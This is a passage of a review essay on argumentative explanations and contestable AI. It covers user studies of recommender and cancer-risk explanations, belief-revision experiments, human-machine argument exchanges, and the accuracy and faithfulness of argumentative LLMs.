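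Before and after the first explanation, participants chose from nine descriptions of how the system worked. Significantly more chose the correct one afterwards, and the format of the explanation made little difference. This is encouraging, but the explanations nearly give the answer away. Someone who has just read that the system inferred a liking for Hepburn from a rating of *My Fair Lady* should easily recognise a description of a system that infers which aspects people like. Participants did not feel they understood the system any better than before.

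Their trust in the system rose. Everyone in this group had just found what they considered a mistake in its output, so the rise is only desirable if their corrections would have improved the recommendations, which the study didn't test. Rago and colleagues relied on their proofs for this and left the experiment for later, saying it would need a long and complex study.

Participants slightly preferred the table to the text, and preferred the text to the conversation, which counts against the claim that people want to argue with a machine. Of the 19 people who saw the conversation, 18 made at least two moves, but some commented that they would rather have all the information up front. These preferences are weak evidence because there were so few participants. Rago and colleagues also point out that people on Mechanical Turk have a reason to finish quickly, which favours the shorter formats.

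The same researchers and the psychologist David Lagnado tested the three formats again for *Argumentative Explanations for Interactive Recommendations* (2021). According to Rago, users understood and trusted the recommender more after explanations in any of the formats, and their preferences again varied widely. He sees this variety as a reason to build one graph that can supply many formats. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but any method whose output can be presented in both a table and a sentence offers some of the same flexibility.

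The 2020 study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing an explanation in between, and none that saw another kind of explanation, such as a plain list of similar films. The improvement that Rago reports from 2021 also comes from comparing users before and after. The studies therefore support the view that explaining this recommender helps people understand it, but they don't show that the argumentation is what helps. Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler (2018), in *Argumentation based explanations*, designed explanations that give both supportive and critical points about each recommended item. They warn that such explanations may not be equally effective for all users, because some people tend to decide rationally and others intuitively, and the two groups attend to different information.

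### Is it the content or the format?

Rago's most careful user study of explanations is *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), which explained predictions from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The study used two methods that give each feature a score, SHAP and Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 resets one feature to a healthy patient's value and reports how far the predicted risk moves. Neither method produces attacks or supports, so the results are not direct evidence about argumentative explanations, but they are relevant to how such explanations should be tested.

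The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP scores in a chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 scores in a chart, and the other half saw them as a list of sentences. After each of four fictional patients, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. With the two formats combined, both the public and the students rated the Occlusion-1 explanations higher than SHAP on understanding and trust. The results are less clear when split by format. The table gives the estimated difference from the SHAP chart in points, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

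| | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion-1 chart | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.39 | +0.57* |
| Occlusion-1 text | +0.80* | +0.67* | +0.46* | +0.23 |

Members of the public seemed to find the simpler method's chart no easier to understand than the complicated method's chart, and the simpler method's whole advantage came from the explanations written in sentences. The students' results were less clear, and the sample was small enough to miss a real difference. Rago and colleagues had no SHAP explanation in sentences because they could not find a wording that was both accurate and readable, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its format.

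Participants also had to pick the correct description of what the scores meant from four options. Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only for Occlusion-1. The scores may have been hard to interpret because they don't add up to the predicted risk. One fictional patient had a predicted risk of 31.9%, and the text said that difficulty swallowing had increased it by 30.8%, her age by 28.7%, indigestion by 22.1% and so on. The six figures total about 108 percentage points. Each is correct by itself, since it measures the effect of changing one feature, but a reader who takes them as shares of the risk will be confused.

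In the film study, people's understanding improved without their noticing. In this study, people rated their understanding as middling to good, then mostly failed to recognise what they had read. Self-reports are evidently a poor substitute for a test of understanding. The comparison of formats also affects how the group can test its own work. If sentences can beat a chart regardless of their content, a trial comparing an argumentative dialogue with a SHAP chart will not show whether people prefer arguments or just prefer words.

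### What people change after an explanation

An interactive system also has to anticipate what a user will believe after hearing an explanation. Classical theories of belief revision often assume that people who meet a contradiction change their beliefs as little as possible. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in three online experiments, without an AI model or argument graph. A typical problem has a rule (worried people find it difficult to concentrate), a fact (a certain person is worried) and a new observation that conflicts with them (she is concentrating well).

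In the first experiment, 62 people explained the conflict in their own words. Of the explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% implied a change to the rule, for example by saying that people with good coping strategies can concentrate anyway, and 17% rejected the fact. In the second experiment, 60 people received explanations of this kind from a source described as trustworthy, and 86% of their revisions were what Vasileiou and colleagues call non-minimal, mostly changes to the rule. That label applies only if a rule counts as more information than a fact. Vasileiou and colleagues note that a standard formal account treats giving up either one as equally acceptable. The changes to the rule are also unsurprising, because a trusted source had just told people about an exception to it.

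The third experiment gives better evidence because another 60 people saw each general rule broken up into statements about particular cases, which let the researchers count the changes. Two thirds of the revisions went further than consistency required. On average, people made 2.14 changes in the simplest problems, where one was enough, and 3.81 in the hardest, where two were enough. Some of the extra changes may be reasonable, because an exception that applies to one worried person could easily apply to the next. Everyone received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how many changes people would have made without one.

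The finding suggests that a system that keeps a model of its user can update that model too cautiously. A user who accepts that coping strategies helped one worried person concentrate may also have stopped believing the rule about everyone else. If the system removes only the belief that caused the conflict, its next explanation may rely on beliefs she no longer holds.

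## Letting people argue with a model and overturn its decisions

A system can also argue with a user without modelling her beliefs. In an argumentative exchange, which Rago and colleagues proposed in 2023, each side has its own QBAF and gradual semantics, which the other cannot see. They share a BAF that at first contains only the disputed argument, and they tell each other whether their view of that argument is positive, neutral or negative.

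The two sides take turns adding attacks and supports to the shared graph. Each side copies the other's additions into its private QBAF, chooses a base score for any argument it didn't already have, and recalculates. The exchange is resolved once both sides agree, and unresolved if they run out of things to add first.

### A worked exchange

In the film example, the machine rates e, "this film is worth watching", at 0.336. The human gives base scores of 0.6 to e, 0.8 to a ("the acting is poor") and 0.2 to b ("the script is good"). She also has two arguments that the machine lacks, again with invented content. Argument d, "the stiff acting is deliberate" (base score 0.6), attacks a, and f, "the dialogue is funny" (base score 0.5), supports b. Her rating of e comes to 0.712. Ratings above 0.5 are positive, so she and the machine disagree.

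Adding a and b to the shared graph changes nothing, because both sides already have them. The machine then adds c, "the lead was miscast", in support of a. The human is sceptical of c and gives it a base score of 0.2, which only lowers her rating of e to 0.648. A base score of 1 would have lowered the rating to 0.432 and settled the conflict in the machine's favour.

It is now her turn, and her strongest unused argument is d. If the machine gives d a base score of 0.6, d cancels out c and the machine's rating of e rises to 0.42, which still counts as negative. If she adds f instead and the machine gives f a base score of 0.5, the strength of b rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the machine's rating of e rises to 0.546. Both sides then rate e positively, which ends the conflict.

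Rago and colleagues call choosing the strongest argument the greedy policy, and choosing the most effective one the counterfactual policy. To apply the counterfactual policy, the human tries each argument on the shared graph, using her own base scores, and compares how far it raises e. Here f raises e by 0.24 and d raises it by 0.216. She is only guessing how the machine will respond, because she can't see its scores. If the machine had given f a base score of 0.3, its rating of e would have reached only 0.462.

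### What the simulations measured

Rago and colleagues tested these policies in simulations with no human participants. For each run, they generated a random graph of 30 arguments and gave each side 15 of them, with random base scores and one of four gradual semantics. They kept only pairs that disagreed and did 1,000 runs per setting. In the runs below, the simulated human used the counterfactual policy and subtracted 0.2 from the base score of every new argument to imitate confirmation bias. The last two columns are calculated by multiplying the published rates.

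| Machine's policy | Base score it gives new arguments | Conflicts resolved | Machine's persuasion rate (share of resolved conflicts) | Human changes sides (all runs) | Machine changes sides (all runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% | 15% | 4% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% | 13% | 29% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% | 11% | 44% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% | 20% | 28% |

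In a comparison setup, the machine listed up to four direct reasons to an equally biased human who couldn't reply. It resolved 8.6% of conflicts. The greedy machine resolved 18.8% through conversation, but only 11.9% when Rago and colleagues limited it to four arguments. Conversation therefore helped, but much of the gain came from its length.

The increase in agreement from the first row to the third comes entirely from the machine changing its position. The counterfactual machine does better than the greedy one because it persuades more humans. Neither result is evidence of better decisions, since the simulation doesn't define which side is right. A machine that gives every new argument the maximum base score resolves the most conflicts, but it is also the easiest to persuade into a mistake, a danger that Rago and colleagues acknowledge.

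The exchanges also depend on what Rago and colleagues call a "lingua franca", meaning that if both sides know two arguments, they must agree on whether one attacks or supports the other. Polberg and Hunter's participants split evenly over that question in the flu vaccine dialogue. Rago and colleagues left the effect of this assumption on real conversations to future work. The model also keeps each side's existing base scores fixed, whereas people in the belief-revision experiments often gave up more of their beliefs than the new information required.

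### The case for contestable AI

An exchange can change a machine's assessment of one case, but a person refused a loan needs the bank to change its decision. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that this requires a different kind of AI system. Their legal basis is Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions. They also cite OECD principles and the British government's plans for regulating AI.

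On their account, a contestable system must be able to explain itself, interact with the person contesting its decision, and correct any fault that she establishes. She in turn must supply grounds for her challenge. They illustrate this with a bank that uses three rules: employment without career breaks counts as continuous, continuous employment earns a loan, and anything else leads to a refusal. An applicant could contest three different things:

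- **The output.** She shows that her employer encouraged her to take the breaks for training.
- **The reasoning in her case.** She objects that the first rule penalises her for taking parental leave.
- **The whole model.** A regulator, without referring to any applicant, objects to the bank's definition of continuous employment.

The second challenge requires an explanation that shows the rule. A SHAP score for "career breaks" would show that this feature counted against her, but not that the bank had treated parental leave as a gap in employment. Counterfactual explanations have a different weakness, because they assume that the model's decision was correct.

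Leofante and colleagues then point to existing work in argumentation on explanation, dialogue and the revision of conflicting information. They conclude that the field is "ideally and uniquely suited" to meet all of these requirements. Their survey supports the claim that argumentation is suited to the task much better than the claim that it is uniquely suited, or that contestable AI "needs" it, as their title says. In their own example, the bank corrects the problem by adding an exception to a rule, which doesn't require an argument graph. Article 22(3) also gives people a right to human intervention, and a competent official with the power to reverse the decision could hear the applicant's case without an argument graph. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that combining the parts into a working system still needs "considerable engineering work".

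### ArgLLMs

The group's most developed attempt at such a system uses a large language model (LLM) to write the arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, describe argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, which judge whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. **Generate.** The LLM writes one argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it finds no convincing argument. At depth 1 the process stops there. At depth 2 the LLM also writes an argument for and against each of these, making six arguments besides the claim.
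2. **Score.** In response to a separate prompt, the LLM gives each argument a confidence between 0% and 100%, which becomes its base score. The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at a confidence that the LLM supplies.
3. **Compute.** DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

In one example, the claim was that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim received a final score of 0.75.

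Freedman and colleagues compared ArgLLMs with asking the LLM directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the LLM writes out its reasoning before answering. They used 500 claims from each of three datasets, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical exam questions (MedClaim). Half the claims were true, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows average accuracy, calculated from their results, for the seven LLMs they tested on all three datasets.

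| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Chain-of-thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| LLM's confidence in the claim, no arguments | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5, depth 1 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5, depth 2 | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| ArgLLM, LLM scores the claim, depth 1 | 74% | 66% | 58% |
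| ArgLLM, LLM scores the claim, depth 2 | 73% | 65% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues say ArgLLMs perform comparably to chain-of-thought. This is fair for the versions in which the LLM scores the claim, although those versions trail by about four points on the medical questions. With GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, direct questioning and chain-of-thought both scored 85% on MedClaim, and the best ArgLLM scored 83%. All the models tested are old by late-2026 standards, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

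The scores in the second step matter a great deal, so Zhou, Dejl and colleagues looked for a better way to obtain them in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025). They compared asking the LLM for a number with three methods that have it write ten samples and measure how much these differ in meaning. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings, asking for a number gave the best accuracy 25 times and was never significantly worse than the best method. Zhou and colleagues used small models and ran each experiment once. They also had to convert the other methods' outputs to a scale from 0 to 1, which probably made those methods less accurate.

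### How faithful is the verdict?

Freedman and colleagues claim that the graph faithfully explains an ArgLLM's decision, in the way that a decision tree's rules explain its output. This is true of the third step, because anyone can redo the DF-QuAD calculation by hand and get the same verdict. Chain-of-thought can't be checked this way, because an LLM can write down one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites evidence that written reasoning leaves out factors that affected the answer.

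The graph doesn't show why the LLM wrote one argument and not another, or why it gave the argument a score of 0.85. The LLM may already be biased towards the claim and give high scores to whatever supports it. An ArgLLM is like a decision tree whose inputs are another model's guesses. The tree's rules explain how the guesses led to the output, but a patient would also need to know where the guesses came from to understand why she got that output.

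The accuracy results make this gap look larger. Asking the LLM for its confidence in the claim, without any arguments, is about as accurate as the best ArgLLMs. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that only the arguments determine the result, accuracy drops by roughly two to seven points. In the Kepler example, the formula implies that the claim started at about 0.7, so the arguments moved it by only about 0.05.

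Zhou and colleagues report a more extreme case. With Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim at depth 1, one of the elaborate scoring methods was no better than guessing (50.4%) when the claim started with a score of 0.5. When the LLM also scored the claim, accuracy rose to 71.4%, although the argument scores were as uninformative as before. Such a graph shows reasons for and against the claim, but the verdict depends mostly on the claim's starting score, which the graph does not explain.

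### What a user can change

A user who disagrees with an ArgLLM can change a base score, or add or remove an argument. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the system wrongly rejects a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who spots the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true".

Freedman and colleagues proved that with DF-QuAD, adding or strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same on the other side never raises it. But the strength can stay the same, as when a new attacker joins one that already has full strength, so the proof doesn't support their statement that a user's intervention "will have a measurable effect". They note that another gradual semantics, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of these properties.

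As with the film recommender, the guarantee covers only the direction of the change. A user could reject a true claim just as easily by lowering the score of a sound argument. Leofante and colleagues expect a contestable system to assess the grounds of a challenge, but an ArgLLM accepts whatever number the user enters. This may suit an expert checking her own work, but a bank couldn't let applicants edit their own scores.

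Dejl and colleagues, who don't include Rago, point out another limit. A correction applies to one case, so the system can repeat the mistake in the next. Their alternative, ArgEval, uses clinical guidelines to build a general graph for each treatment and specifies when each argument applies. A correction to the graph, good or bad, can therefore affect many patients. They tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and nine treatments. After looking at one patient, they adjusted some scores and clarified the descriptions of two items of patient information. Agreement with labels based on an oncologist's advice rose from 80.1% to 87.8% across all the patients. The researchers made these corrections themselves and deliberately started from a version with middling performance, so the experiment shows what well-chosen corrections can do.

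### Starting from the desired verdict

Editing scores by hand is impractical in a large graph. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm instead. Their graphs also give each attack or support a weight between 0 and 1, which can represent how much a user cares about, say, the acting in a film. The user chooses the final strength she wants, and the algorithm looks for weights that produce it. It changes each weight very slightly, measures the effect on the final strength, adjusts all the weights to bring that strength closer to the target, and repeats.

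Yin and colleagues proved that, for the usual semantics and graphs without loops, the strengths a user can reach form an unbroken range, and they showed how to calculate its ends. On random graphs resembling recommender systems, with 100 graphs of each size, the search algorithm always got within 0.01 of its target, in under 1.5 seconds on average. But they had set each target at the middle of the reachable range, so the test shows that the search works without showing that users can get the verdicts they want.

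Their film example shows the difference. The film is rated 0.827, and a user wants 0.3. The published figures imply that no choice of weights can lower the rating below about 0.78. Acting and themes support the film with strengths of 0.168 and 0.125, and the single attacker has a strength of 0.02. Even if the user ignores both supporters and gives the attacker full weight, most of the rating remains, because it comes from the film's base score. To reach 0.3, she would have to contest the base score directly.

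The method also reverses the usual order of an argument, since the user states her conclusion first and the algorithm then finds weights to fit it. This is reasonable for film recommendations, because the weights are meant to represent her tastes and her disagreement is evidence about them, but with a loan or a diagnosis, wanting a different answer isn't a reason to change it.

### Deciding with people

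Two position papers from 2026 give argumentation a larger role. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) call for AI systems that reason "with humans rather than for them". In their medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. The doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, the system recalculates, and the recommendation may change. An LLM would write the arguments and link each one to its source text, so that the doctor could check for invented evidence.

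They compare this with evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. Miller worries that people who see a recommendation first tend to accept or dismiss it without much thought. An evaluative system instead presents several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each and leaves the decision to the person.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose weighted QBAFs as a formal basis for Miller's idea. In their illustration, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. With every base score at 0.5 and every link at full weight, antivirals and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. Unlike a plain list of evidence, this structure can represent a diagnosis both as a conclusion from the symptoms and as a reason for a treatment.

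However, a ranking brings back some of what Miller wanted to avoid. Yin and colleagues say that it expresses the system's preferences and isn't a final decision, but a busy doctor could easily read the top item as a recommendation. An experiment could test whether doctors do this. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposal assumes somebody has already built the graph correctly, that users could manipulate it with misleading evidence, and that some disagreements may never be resolved.

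Vasileiou and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether people would benefit. Checking and correcting a system's arguments might take more time and mental effort than making the decision alone. Nobody knows whether people would find the mistakes, or whether a person and a machine would make fewer errors together than either would alone. The system would also have to convey how uncertain its arguments are without making people trust it too much or too little. Even a depth-2 ArgLLM gives its user six arguments and seven scores to check for a yes-or-no question, and Freedman and colleagues had yet to test it with users.
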